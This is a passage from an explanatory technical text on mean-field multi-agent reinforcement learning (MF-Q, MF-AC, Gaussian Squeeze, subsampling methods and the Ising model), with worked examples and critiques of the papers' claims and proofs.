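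An agent's Boltzmann policy takes as input the mean action, which is the average of the actions its neighbours are about to take. The neighbours also use Boltzmann policies, so their actions depend on their own mean actions. Because every agent on the grid is a neighbour of its neighbours, those mean actions include the agent's own action, so no agent can choose first.

Yang and colleagues break the circle by starting from the previous mean action, written $\bar{a}_-$. They alternate between two calculations. The first draws an action for every neighbour from its policy, given its previous mean action, and averages the results:

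$$\bar{a}^j = \frac{1}{N^j}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(j)} a^k, \qquad a^k \sim \pi^k(\cdot \mid s, \bar{a}^k_-)$$

The other puts this new average into the Boltzmann formula, which gives agent $j$ a new policy. In the next round, the new average becomes the previous one.

Suppose the agents have finished tables and a temperature of 1, and the agent in the centre of the grid has just seen one of its four neighbours go up. It goes down with probability 0.88. Its neighbours draw their own actions based on what they saw, and suppose all five agents go down. The centre agent earns 2, and the share of its neighbours going up falls from 0.25 to zero. At that share, down is worth 2 and up is worth −2, so its probability of going down rises to 0.98 for the next step. The agent chose its action using the entries for a share of 0.25, but the reward updates the entry for a share of zero because none of its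 neighbours went up.

One could repeat the two calculations before anyone acts, until the mean actions and the policies are consistent with each other. Yang and colleagues mean such a point when they discuss convergence, and whether the repetition reaches one depends on the temperature. But their pseudocode makes a single pass per time step, so the agents can only approach consistency while they play. The first step has no previous mean action, so the algorithm has to start from an arbitrary one. Deligentfool uses a vector of zeros, which no group of agents could produce, because the shares in a real mean action add up to one.

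### MF-Q

In MF-Q, the Q-function is a neural network, $Q_\phi$, with weights $\phi$. It receives the state and the mean action and estimates the value of the agent's actions. A second network with the same structure, the target network, has its own weights $\phi_-$, which follow those of the first network slowly. In the pseudocode of Yang and colleagues, each time step goes as follows:

1. Every agent draws an action from its Boltzmann policy, using the current mean action, which is left over from the previous step.
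2. The algorithm averages the new actions in each neighbourhood to get the new mean actions.
3. The agents carry out their actions, receive their rewards, and the environment moves to the next state.
4. A replay buffer stores the state, the actions, the rewards, the next state and the new mean actions.
5. For each agent, the algorithm picks $K$ stored steps at random and adjusts the weights of $Q_\phi$ to fit them better.
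6. The target network moves a small way towards the updated network.

Step 5 needs a target for each stored step, which plays the part of the bracket in the table update:

$$y^j = r^j + \gamma\, v^j(s'), \qquad v^j(s') = \sum_{a^j}\pi^j(a^j\mid s',\bar{a}^j)\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\phi_-}^j(s',a^j,\bar{a}^j)\big]$$

The expectation is over the neighbours' possible actions. Yang and colleagues call $v^j$ the mean-field value function. It averages over the agent's own actions, weighted by their probabilities under its policy, whereas ordinary Q-learning takes the highest value and Nash Q-learning solves for an equilibrium. If the next state offers two actions worth 1 and −1 and the temperature is 1, the mean-field value is $0.88\times 1 + 0.12\times(-1) = 0.76$, and the maximum is 1. The agent can expect only the lower value because it sometimes explores. As the temperature falls, the mean-field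 value approaches the maximum.

Computing the expectation over every combination of neighbours' actions would bring back the problem the method is meant to avoid. The pseudocode instead reuses the stored mean action in place of the next one and draws a single action for the agent. Deligentfool stays closer to ordinary deep Q-learning. It uses the current network to pick the action with the highest value in the next state and the target network to calculate that action's value, without using a temperature.

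The algorithm then reduces the average squared difference between the targets and the network's estimates:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi^j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum\big(y^j - Q_{\phi}^j(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j)\big)^2$$

The update moves the network's weights in the direction $(y-Q_\phi)\nabla_\phi Q_\phi$, which brings the estimate $Q_\phi$ closer to the target $y$. With a table, the gradient $\nabla_\phi Q_\phi$ would be 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for all others, so the update would be the same as in the grid example. In a network, each weight affects many estimates at once, so a reward earned when 20% of the neighbours rushed also changes the estimate for 21%. This is useful in a large population, where the exact same mean action may rarely occur twice.

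The target network is there because the targets contain Q-values themselves. If one network supplied both sides of the difference, every adjustment would also shift the value it was trying to reach. With the target network, step 6 sets

$$\phi_- \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\phi_-$$

with a small $\tau$. Deligentfool uses 0.005, so the target network needs about 138 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed set of weights.

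Keeping the mean action in the replay buffer also helps with outdated experience. Suppose a record from the grid shows that an agent went down, none of its neighbours went up, and it earned 2. That record stays true however the neighbours behave later. Without the mean action, it would become misleading as soon as the neighbours started going up. In games with states, this helps only partly, because the value of the next state still depends on what the neighbours will do there.

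### MF-AC

In MF-Q, the policy is a by-product of the Q-values. MF-AC keeps the two apart. Its critic is a mean-field Q-function, $Q_\phi(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j)$, which learns from the same targets and the same loss as in MF-Q. Its actor is a separate network, $\pi_\theta$, which turns the state directly into action probabilities. The actor's weights $\theta$ follow the sampled policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^j\mid s)\; Q_\phi(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j)$$

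Here $J$ is the actor's expected reward. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. The critic's value determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the value is negative.

On the grid, an actor needs only one weight, θ. It goes down with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 at the starting value $\theta = 0$. If it goes down while all its neighbours do the same, the gradient of the log-probability of its action is 0.5 and the critic's value is 2, so their product is 1. A step of size 0.1 raises θ to 0.1 and the probability of going down to 0.525. If it had gone up instead, the gradient would have been −0.5 and the value −2, so the product and the update to θ would have been the same.

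This symmetry depends on rewards centred on zero. If every reward were 10 points higher, an agent that went up while its four neighbours went down would still earn 8, and each such step would make going up more likely. Going down would earn 12, so the agent would still learn to favour it in the long run, but learning would be much noisier. Deligentfool's version deals with this by subtracting the critic's estimate of a typical outcome from the rewards the agent collected, so that only actions that do better than usual become more likely. Its critic therefore estimates one value for the situation as a whole instead of one for each action.

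For the battle games, Yang and colleagues also give the actor's output a temperature of 0.1 and add a loss term that rewards randomness, which keeps the policy from narrowing to a few actions too early. They describe MF-AC as on-policy, meaning it learns from actions chosen by its current policy, but their pseudocode trains it from a replay buffer that also holds actions from earlier policies. Deligentfool follows the on-policy description by emptying the buffer after each round of training.

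For a user, the more important difference between the two algorithms is that an MF-Q agent needs a mean action to choose its own action, since its Q-function takes one as input. In MF-AC, only the critic uses the mean action, so the trained actor can run on the agent's own observations alone, as in MADDPG.

The drawback is that the actor cannot react to a change in the mean action unless the change shows up in what it observes. Suppose a group of MF-AC agents has learned to go down on the grid, and one of them is moved to a group that goes up. The grid has no state that reflects the change, so the agent keeps going down and loses 2 points at every step. An MF-Q agent would observe a share of 1, use the values at the other end of its table and switch to going up.

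### One step behind

At run time, an MF-Q agent needs the state and its neighbours' latest mean action. Unlike a Nash Q-learner, it does not need their rewards. A simulation can easily compute this average because it has every agent's action. Deligentfool computes one average for each army and gives it to every soldier in that army, so each agent's "neighbours'" average includes its own action. This hardly matters with 64 soldiers, but it would on the grid. Ma and colleagues let their agents see only part of the battlefield but still assume that they know what the others did last. A car or robot would have to watch its neighbours or receive the average by radio. If it could do neither, it would have to estimate the average from other information.

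Even an exact average is one step old when the agent uses it. With many neighbours, random changes in the average between steps are small, but Ma and colleagues point out that the average action of only two neighbours can swing drastically.

A large neighbourhood does not help if the situation changes. Hundreds of cars waiting at a red light have a very stable mean action, but it does not predict what they will do when the light turns green. Park and colleagues, who study taxi drivers, warn that relying on past mean actions can delay the agents' responses to one another, so they train a network to predict the current mean action instead.

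The lag can also trap agents that know the game perfectly. Take a 4×4 version of the grid, with ups and downs arranged like a checkerboard, finished Q-tables and a temperature close to zero. All four neighbours of every agent have just gone the other way, so every agent switches to join them. Since they all switch together, the checkerboard returns with its colours swapped, and each agent earns −2 again, step after step. Every Q-value is correct, but the agents act as if their neighbours were going to repeat themselves. A single agent that fails to switch does not end the cycle, because one step later the full checkerboard is back. Several agents have to deviate at the same time, which is unlikely unless the temperature is higher. (The original 3×3 grid has no such pattern, since two of the three agents in any row must agree.)

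One way to account for the lag is to build it into the Q-function. In the pseudocode of Yang and colleagues, the buffer stores the mean action of the step that produced the reward. Deligentfool's program instead stores the mean action from the previous step, which is the one the agent had when it chose its action. Yang and colleagues describe their table for the Ising model the same way. The Q-function then estimates what an action earns given what the neighbours did in the previous step, rather than what they do in the current one. An agent can learn that cars which have all just yielded tend to rush next. But the estimate then depends on the neighbours' habits as well as the rules of the game, so it goes out of date when they learn something new.

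## Sharing a road among 1,000 agents: what the average saves in computation

On the 3×3 grid, an agent could keep its Q-function in a table with ten entries. The Gaussian Squeeze, another test in the 2018 paper, has up to 1,000 agents with ten actions each, and a table with an entry for every possible mean action would be far too large for any computer. The agents affect one another's rewards only through their average, so the task is close to ideal for the method. It also lets us count how much computation the average saves compared with tracking every agent, and see where it saves none.

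### Room for 445 vehicles

Each agent is a traffic controller that sends between 0 and 9 vehicles onto a main road. All controllers decide at the same time and receive the same reward, which depends on the total number of vehicles, $x$:

$$G(x) = x\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor $x$ raises the reward as traffic grows, and the exponential shrinks the reward when the total is far from $\mu$. Yang and colleagues set $\mu$ to 400 and $\sigma$ to 200. The reward then peaks at 423, with 445 vehicles on the road, and falls to 0.12 at 1,000 vehicles. Like the grid game, the task has no state.

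The experiments used 100, 500 and 1,000 controllers on the same road. Each controller in the larger groups therefore has to send fewer vehicles, which makes the task harder.

| Controllers | Vehicles per controller at the peak | Average total if all choose at random | Reward at that total | Best reward if all choose the same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.45 | 450 | 423 | 400 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 2,250 | about $10^{-34}$ | 389 |
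| 1,000 | 0.445 | 4,500 | about $10^{-179}$ | 0.12 |

With 100 controllers, learning can barely improve the score. Random choices put 450 vehicles on the road on average and, even with variation around that total, earn about 413 points, or 98% of the maximum. With 500 controllers, random choices earn practically nothing, but the group can still get 389 points if every controller sends one vehicle.

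If all 1,000 controllers send one vehicle each, the road jams, and if none does, it stays empty, so some have to send a vehicle while others in exactly the same situation do not. A shared Q-function that depends only on the mean action would lead them all to practically the same action. Yang and colleagues train one Q-network for all agents but also give it a vector that identifies the agent, so it can learn different values for different controllers. In MF-AC, each agent has its own actor.

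### Four baselines and two successes

Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and MF-AC with four other methods: independent Q-learning, two variants of it designed for cooperation, and MAAC, a version of MADDPG for discrete actions. Of the two variants, Frequency Maximum Q-value (FMQ) raises the Q-values of actions that have often produced good rewards, and Recursive FMQ estimates those frequencies in a more refined way. To measure progress, the researchers turned off exploration and had every agent take the action it currently estimated to be best.

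With 100 controllers, all six methods did very well, as expected when random choices nearly reach the maximum. With 500 and 1,000 controllers, MF-Q and MF-AC learned the best allocation after a few iterations, with MF-Q learning faster, while the four baselines did not learn at all.

The comparison with independent Q-learning is the most informative. Both methods use a three-layer network, the same learning rate and the same vector to identify the agent. MF-Q's network also takes the mean action, which is ten numbers, as input, and this addition explains why MF-Q succeeds and independent Q-learning fails.

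Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration noise, the random variation in an agent's reward caused by other agents trying out actions. In a rough example, 1,000 controllers each pick a random number in 5% of the steps, and their total averages 300 vehicles. The road has spare capacity, so one more vehicle would raise the reward by about 1.9 points. But exploration gives the total a standard deviation of about 37 vehicles, which changes the reward by about 70 points. An independent learner would have to average about 1,300 trials of an action to reduce the random error to the size of the one-vehicle effect, and by then the other controllers would have changed their policies.

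Exploration also changes the total number of vehicles on the road. If every controller prefers 0 but picks a random number in 10% of the steps, the road carries 450 vehicles on average. The group then earns close to the maximum reward, and no independent learner has a reason to change its preference. When the experimenters switch exploration off, the road is empty and the reward drops to zero.

In principle, a mean-field learner avoids both difficulties. Its own action and the mean action of the other 999 controllers determine the total exactly, so the reward has no noise once the network takes both as inputs. The learner can also learn separate values for a road that exploring controllers have filled and for an empty one.

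This account does not quite fit the failure of MAAC. Its critic receives every controller's action, including the exploratory ones, so its inputs also determine the total. Yang and colleagues write that MAAC could not handle the "non-aggregated noises" of exploration, and the lack of aggregation was probably the main problem. With 1,000 controllers and one-hot actions, the critic has thousands of inputs and must learn from data that only their weighted sum matters, which is difficult. Taking the mean action does most of this aggregation in advance.

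Noise also doesn't explain how any method began to learn. As the table shows, 1,000 controllers that choose at random earn about $10^{-179}$, which a computer using single-precision numbers would store as zero. Until the total falls to around 1,000 vehicles, every action appears to earn the same zero reward, with or without the mean action. Q-learners mostly start with whichever action their untrained network rates highest, rather than choosing purely at random. Their first totals therefore depend on the network's initial weights and on the exploration rate, and the paper does not give the rate. Some of the difference between methods may come from these starting totals.

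### How much the task favours the average

In a task where a vehicle counts the same no matter which controller sends it, replacing the controllers by their average loses no information an agent needs. The mean action records what share of the other controllers sent each number of vehicles from 0 to 9, which is more detail than necessary, because the reward depends only on the total they sent. The road is equally full whether 10 controllers send 9 vehicles each or 90 send one each.

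The Gaussian Squeeze is therefore good evidence that the average can remove exploration noise, but weak evidence about tasks where it matters which agent does what. Yang and colleagues present it as a way to isolate the effect of exploration noise on learning.

A more recent experiment, in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026), supports the same reading. It used a harder version with continuous actions and 50 consecutive steps. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded games without further trials. The paper's method generates plans for the agents with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The paper compares this method with nine others on a scale where 0 is the reward of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert one.

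With 1,000 agents, an offline version of MF-Q scored between 61.5 and 78.4, depending on the quality of the recordings. A diffusion planner that treated each agent separately scored between 36.7 and 55.8. The three methods that beat MF-Q, with scores of up to 87.1, also used information about the whole population. When Li and colleagues removed the interaction with the population from their method, it lost 40.8 points on this task, compared with 11.7 on the Ising model.

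This result is limited evidence about MF-Q for two reasons. First, the researchers recorded the games with agents trained by MF-Q, which they acknowledge gives MF-Q an advantage on expert recordings. Second, the mean action was not sufficient by itself, because two other offline methods reached only 55.2 and 58.6 on the same expert recordings when given a mean-action critic.

### Counting actions

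How large the saving is depends on whether one counts table entries, network inputs, training data or running time. The number of table entries falls the most. From the point of view of one of 100 controllers, the other 99 have $10^{99}$ joint actions. To count the possible mean actions, one counts the ways to divide $N-1$ agents among $D$ actions:

$$\binom{N-1+D-1}{D-1} = \binom{108}{9} \approx 3.9\times 10^{12}$$

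This removes 86 of the 99 zeros but still leaves too many entries for a table. With ten possible actions for the agent itself and four bytes per value, the table would take about 156 terabytes. It would also grow with the population, because for large $N$ the number of entries rises roughly as $N^{D-1}$, which is $N^9$ here.

| | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Joint actions of the others | $10^{99}$ | $10^{999}$ |
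| Possible mean actions | $3.9\times 10^{12}$ | $2.9\times 10^{21}$ |
| Possible vehicle totals of the others | 892 | 8,992 |
| Network inputs for all the others' actions | 990 | 9,990 |
| Network inputs for the mean action | 10 | 10 |

The number of actions matters more than the number of agents. If each controller could only send one vehicle or none, 99 others would have just 100 possible mean actions, and MF-Q could use a table. With ten actions, it needs a neural network instead.

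With a neural network critic, the saving comes from having fewer inputs. A critic that receives the one-hot actions of 99 other agents has 990 inputs, while one that receives their mean action has 10. If the first layer has 64 units, it has 63,360 weights in the first case and 640 in the second. With 1,000 agents, the first critic has 639,360 weights in that layer, while the mean-action critic stays the same size, except for anything added to distinguish the agents. The saving is considerable but grows only linearly with the number of agents, because each additional agent adds ten numbers to a central critic's input.

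Neither count measures how much experience the agents need. The network needs training data from a variety of mean actions, though not from all $3.9\times 10^{12}$. When 1,000 agents share one Q-network, each time step yields 1,000 training records, but all of them contain nearly the same mean action, since leaving out a different agent each time changes the average by at most one part in 999. Each step therefore provides data on roughly one level of traffic, and data on other levels comes only when the group as a whole behaves differently.

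The network also has to be accurate. At 300 vehicles, sending one more adds 1.9 points to a reward that ranges up to 423, so an error of half a percent in the estimated values can hide which action is better. The mean action removes the noise from the data, but each agent's influence on the total remains small.

### Counting time

The 2018 paper gives no running times, so we can only infer its savings in computing time. A later paper by He and colleagues compared the speed of mean-field learning with that of learning from exact action counts. MF-Q takes slightly more computation per step than independent Q-learning, which has no mean action to compute, needs no information about the other agents and uses a slightly smaller network. The extra computation is worthwhile only if MF-Q learns something that independent Q-learning cannot.

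Using mean actions takes less computation than following every agent individually. If each of 1,000 agents has its own critic with 9,990 inputs for the others' actions, the critics process about ten million numbers to evaluate a single joint action. With mean actions, they process 10,000, though computing the averages takes some additional work.

According to Carmona and Laurière, simulating a population of $N$ agents takes $O(N^2)$ operations per time step if the interaction of every pair is evaluated, but only $O(N)$ if agents interact only through a fixed number of population averages. For 1,000 agents, that is nearly a million ordered pairs, compared with 1,000 contributions to an average and 1,000 updates. A population ten times as large takes a hundred times as many operations in the first case and ten times as many in the second.

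The rule assumes that evaluating a pair, adding an agent to an average and updating an agent each take a constant amount of time. It covers only the computation needed for simulation, because solving the control problem also depends on how the distribution is represented and how accurate the solution has to be. In the Gaussian Squeeze, the rule gives no difference between the methods in the environment's computation, because the program that computes the reward adds up 1,000 numbers whichever algorithm is learning.

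The $O(N)$ figure also relies on the agents using the same averages. Leaving each agent out of its own average makes little difference, because one can add up all the actions once and then subtract each agent's own. But in many applications, every agent has a different neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods overlap. If each of $N$ agents has $k$ neighbours, computing the averages one by one takes about $Nk$ additions. On a grid with four neighbours each, that is only $4N$. If each agent has half the population as neighbours, it is about $N^2/2$, or 500,000 additions for 1,000 agents.

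Regular layouts make the average faster to compute. When cars on a single road each consider the 50 cars ahead and the 50 behind, the neighbourhoods of two successive cars differ by only a few members, so a program can update the previous car's action counts instead of recounting. On a grid with rectangular neighbourhoods, it can store running totals and calculate the count for any rectangle from four of them. Irregular networks have no such general shortcut, but the average still replaces $k$ evaluations of a pairwise function, which may be a neural network, with $k$ additions to a list of counts and one evaluation. An addition takes far less computation than an evaluation.

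### Learning with k agents instead of n

If the average of the whole population is hard to obtain or takes too much computation to learn with, one can use the average of a sample instead. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, an algorithm with a guarantee. They consider one global agent, such as a coordinator, and $n$ local agents of the same kind, all working for a common reward. Unlike the traffic controllers, each local agent has its own state, such as its position in a warehouse.

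Adding states makes a table over averages much larger. An action can have different consequences in different states, so the table needs an entry for every possible division of the agents among the pairs of state and action. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ pairs, and the number of divisions grows as $n^{|S||A|-1}$. The exponent is one less than the number of pairs because the shares have to add up to one. Four states and five actions make 20 pairs, and 50 agents can divide themselves among these in $4.6\times 10^{16}$ ways. Although this growth is polynomial in $n$, its degree is 19, which makes the table impractically large for almost any population.

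SUBSAMPLE-MFQ learns as if the population consisted of only $k$ local agents. It has a learning stage and an execution stage:

1. It picks $k$ local agents, ignores the rest, and defines the reward of this small system as the global agent's part plus the average of the $k$ local parts.
2. It computes a Q-function for the small system by value iteration, which goes through the entire table again and again and updates each entry from the reward and the best value of the next state. Because the rules of the environment are unknown, it estimates each next value from $m$ random outcomes drawn from a simulator.
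3. When the agents act, the global agent draws $k$ local agents at random at every time step and takes the action that the Q-function recommends for that sample.
4. Each local agent draws $k-1$ others in the same way and acts as though the $k$ of them were the whole population.

The size of the table now depends on $k$ instead of $n$. With $k = 8$, there are about 2.2 million ways to divide the agents among the 20 state-action pairs, whether the real population has 50 agents or 50,000. When $k$ is small and there are many states and actions, the algorithm can also use an ordinary table that lists the $k$ agents separately.

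Sampling works here for the same reason as in an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on how many people it asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. If a quarter of all agents are in some state, their share in a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and quadrupling the sample halves it. The proof of Anand and colleagues builds on this in three steps. It shows that the Q-function changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution of the agents, so a small sampling error causes only a small error in the Q-values. It then bounds the sampling error itself. Finally, it adds up what the agents lose over time by acting on slightly wrong values. The result is that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

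$$\frac{\tilde{r}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,L}\;+\;\frac{4}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the largest possible reward, and $L$ is a logarithm that depends on $k$ and the numbers of states and actions. For a large population, $(n-k+1)/n$ is close to 1, so $n$ disappears and an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ remains. This error comes from looking at a sample, and it is separate from the error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ that arises from treating a finite population as infinite.

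The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with $k$ than for its numerical value. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9, four local states, five local actions and a global agent with only one action, no policy can earn more than 10. For a large population, the bound exceeds 10 until $k$ reaches about 2,800, so below that it is too loose to rule out any policy. Anand and colleagues note that the bound's dependence on the discount may be looser than necessary.

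They highlight setting $k$ in proportion to $\log n$. The amount of data then grows only as a power of $\log n$, an exponential improvement over a power of $n$. The error still goes to zero as the population grows, but very slowly. Between a thousand agents and a million, $\log n$ doubles, so the factor $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ in the error falls by less than a third. The exponent in the amount of data is still $|S||A|$, so sampling removes the difficulty of having many agents but not of having many states and actions.

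### What the timings cover

Anand and colleagues tested the algorithm on a server with a two-core processor and 12 gigabytes of memory. In one task, eight local agents moved on a 6×6 grid around a global agent. The reward rose steadily with $k$, and with fewer than eight sampled agents it was only slightly lower than with all of them. In another task with eight agents, called Gaussian Squeeze, they plotted training time in minutes against $k$. They describe the speedup over learning with all eight agents as exponential but do not state a factor. In a version with 50 agents, the reward again rose with $k$.

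These tests are small compared with the problems the theory is meant to address. With only eight agents, sampling is hardly necessary. The algorithm also used just 20 simulated outcomes per update, while the lemma behind the guarantee requires a number that grows as $k^{3.5+|S||A|}$. For eight sampled agents and the timed task's 20 state-action pairs, this expression exceeds $10^{21}$.

The timed task also differs from the 2018 task. The guarantee requires a reward that is an average of separate terms for the local agents, and a bell-shaped function of the total does not have that form. Anand and colleagues therefore gave each controller a lane with one of four levels of traffic and rewarded it for having a level close to the average. In their description, the number of vehicles a controller sends affects only a penalty, not the lanes, so sending none is a best choice whatever the others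 do. The experiment can show how training time grows with $k$, but it provides little evidence about whether sampled agents can coordinate.

In the original task, sampling would reduce the reward. If 445 of 1,000 controllers send one vehicle each, an estimate of the total from a sample of 100 controllers has a standard deviation of about 47 vehicles. Correcting the traffic with an error of that size would lower the reward from 423 to about 398, a loss of 6%. The same error would lower the reward more in a task with a narrower peak.

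### When the coordinator sees only a sample

SUBSAMPLE-MFQ assumes that local agents can observe the states of $k-1$ others whenever they act. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, the global agent can observe only $k$ local agents at each step because communication is limited, and each local agent observes only its own state and the global agent's. The best policy for the whole system would generally require every agent's state, so these agents can neither learn nor execute it.

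They aim instead for an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. Their algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, first holds the local agents' shared policy fixed and trains the global agent on samples of $k$ local agents, much as in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. It then holds the global agent's policy fixed and trains the local policy, before repeating both steps. It accepts a new policy only if the estimated reward rises by more than a set tolerance, and stops when a newly trained policy makes no clear difference.

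The process must end because all agents share one reward, which has an upper limit, and every accepted change raises it by at least a minimum amount. In a game with conflicting interests, one side's improvement could undo the other's, and the turns might never end. Anand and Karmarkar prove that, with high probability, the resulting policies are an approximate equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors.

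The amount of data again depends on $k$, not $n$. It also depends less on the number of actions, which now multiplies the bound instead of appearing in the exponent. With four local states, the bound grows as $k^{12.5}$ for any number of actions, whereas in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ the bound on the table alone grows as $k^{20}$ with five actions and $k^{40}$ with ten.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because an equilibrium can be far from the best outcome. In an extreme case, all 1,000 controllers on the road send nine vehicles each, so the total is 9,000 and the reward is practically zero. If one controller stops sending vehicles, the total only falls to 8,991 and the reward is still practically zero, so no controller can gain noticeably by changing alone. ALTERNATING-MARL would not necessarily get stuck there, since its local agents share one policy and change it together. But the global agent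 and the local agents can still settle on a pair of policies that neither side can improve without the other.

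## The Ising model: temperature, equilibrium and the convergence proof

Yang and colleagues also tested MF-Q on the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists had already solved. Standard simulations show how ordered the system should be at each temperature when agents act partly at random. The model is also simple enough to check the paper's convergence theorem by hand. MF-Q does well on the test, but the proof of the theorem has serious gaps.

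### A magnet made of agents

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each pointing up or down. Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, while heat makes spins flip at random. At low temperatures most spins align, which makes the material magnetic. Above a threshold called the Curie temperature, the random flips break this alignment and the magnetization disappears.

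Yang and colleagues turn this into a game by making each spin an agent whose action $a^j$ is +1 for up or −1 for down. They used a 20×20 grid, so there are 400 agents with four neighbours each. Their general formula includes an external magnetic field, which they set to zero. Agent $j$, with neighbours $k_1$ to $k_4$, then earns

$$r^j = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,a^j\big(a^{k_1}+a^{k_2}+a^{k_3}+a^{k_4}\big),$$

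where $\lambda$ sets how much a spin gains by agreeing with its neighbours. The game has no state. The agents do not know the formula and have to learn from their rewards.

With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards match those of the 3×3 grid game, from −2 when no neighbour agrees to 2 when all four do. That game is therefore a very small Ising model, and the same ten-entry table is enough for each agent here.

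### The comparison with simulation

In thermal equilibrium, an arrangement of spins with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $\exp(-E/T)$. A grid of 400 spins has $2^{400}$ arrangements, too many to list, so physicists draw samples. Yang and colleagues used the Metropolis method, which picks a random spin and calculates how flipping it would change its energy. If the energy would fall, the spin flips. If it would rise by $\Delta E$, the spin flips with probability $\exp(-\Delta E/T)$. For example, a spin that agrees with three of its four neighbours has an energy of −1, which a flip would raise to 1. At a temperature of 1.2, the probability of this flip is $\exp(-2/1.2) \approx 0.19$.

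To compare the two methods, the researchers used the order parameter, which is the difference between the numbers of up and down spins divided by the total:

$$\xi = \frac{|N_\uparrow - N_\downarrow|}{N}$$

The order parameter is the difference between the numbers of up and down spins, ignoring sign, divided by the total number of spins. It is 1 when all spins align and 0.5 when 300 of the 400 point the same way. If each spin were equally likely to point up or down, independently of the others, the order parameter would average about 0.04, because 400 random spins rarely split exactly in half.

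The order parameter of MF-Q nearly coincided with that of the simulation as temperature varied, and the phase change occurred near 1.2 in both. The spin arrangements also looked alike. Almost all spins aligned at 0.9, patches of opposite spins formed at 1.2, and the pattern was random at a higher temperature. Yang and colleagues describe this as the first solution of the Ising model by model-free reinforcement learning, which here means learning without knowledge of the energy function.

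They also measured the squared difference between the learned Q-values and the rewards. It became small at low temperatures but stayed larger near the Curie temperature. They attribute this to the randomness of the phase change, but that cannot be the whole explanation. An agent's action and the current average of its neighbours determine its reward exactly, so a Q-table indexed by these two values would end up without error at any temperature. The error remains because the Ising version of MF-Q uses the average from the previous step. Neighbours usually repeat their actions from one step to the next at low temperatures, but often change them near the phase change.

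Other learning rules can produce a similar phase change. In *Ordering through learning in two-dimensional Ising spins*, Sampat, Verma and colleagues (2021) gave each spin information only about whether it was in the majority or the minority among its nearest neighbours. The spins chose actions by the ε-greedy rule, with ε acting as the temperature. As ε rose, the grid changed from order to disorder. Critical exponents measure how quickly quantities like the magnetization vary close to such a transition. With low learning rates, these exponents approached the exact values for the two-dimensional Ising model.

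Li and colleagues also included the Ising game in their offline benchmark. With 1,000 agents and expert recordings, MF-Q scored 94.3, the best result of the ten methods. When an algorithm other than MF-Q produced the recordings, their diffusion planner scored 4.1 points higher than MF-Q.

### A learned rule that physicists already used

The reward simplifies to

$$r^j = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,a^j\cdot 4m^j = 2\lambda\,a^j m^j,$$

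where $m^j$ is the mean spin of the four neighbours, the share pointing up minus the share pointing down. The neighbours affect the reward only through this mean, so replacing them by it involves no approximation. A fully trained table that uses the current mean contains the values $Q(a,m) = 2\lambda a m$. If we put these into the Boltzmann policy, the probability of pointing up is

$$\pi(\text{up}\mid m) = \frac{e^{2\lambda m/T}}{e^{2\lambda m/T}+e^{-2\lambda m/T}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\lambda m}{T}\right)\right].$$

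The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly a straight line with slope 1 near zero. At $\lambda = 1$ and a temperature of 1.2, a spin points up with probability 0.84 if three of its four neighbours are up, and 0.97 if all four are.

Physicists call this rule heat-bath sampling: it picks one spin and redraws it from its equilibrium distribution, given the spins around it. Cirillo, Nardi and Polosa, in *Magnetic order in the Ising model with parallel dynamics*, write its probabilities in the same tanh form, and the two formulas are identical when the interaction strength is the same. Applying the rule repeatedly, one spin at a time, leads to the equilibrium distribution of the Ising model. The Metropolis method has the same equilibrium but somewhat different flip probabilities. At temperature 1.2, for instance, a spin that agrees with three of its four neighbours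 flips with probability 0.16 under the heat bath and 0.19 under Metropolis.

Trained agents that took turns would therefore simulate the Ising model exactly. Each agent has to learn ten numbers, and the phase change follows from the sampling rule, so the claim to have solved the Ising model sounds larger than it is. The task is still a useful test, because the agents have to learn these numbers while all their neighbours are learning too.

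### Why the phase change is at 1.2 and not at 2

Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944. For the reward above, his solution puts the critical temperature of an infinite grid at

$$T_c = \frac{\lambda}{\ln(1+\sqrt2)} \approx 1.13\,\lambda.$$

The paper only requires $\lambda$ to be positive, but the reported 1.2 fits $\lambda = 1$. We should not expect an exact match, because order in a grid of 400 spins fades over a range of temperatures instead of vanishing at a single temperature.

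The match depends on how one counts energy. The total-energy formula in the appendix of Yang and colleagues sums every spin's interactions with its neighbours, so it counts each pair twice. A simulation using that total would have its phase change near 2.27. The reported value suggests that the program compared only the chosen spin's energy before and after a flip.

Mean-field theory as physicists usually apply it gives a different answer. It replaces a spin's four neighbours with the average of the entire grid, $m$. Every spin then has the same probability of pointing up, and its expected value is $\tanh(2\lambda m/T)$. Since the average of the grid has to equal the average of its spins,

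$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{2\lambda m}{T}\right).$$

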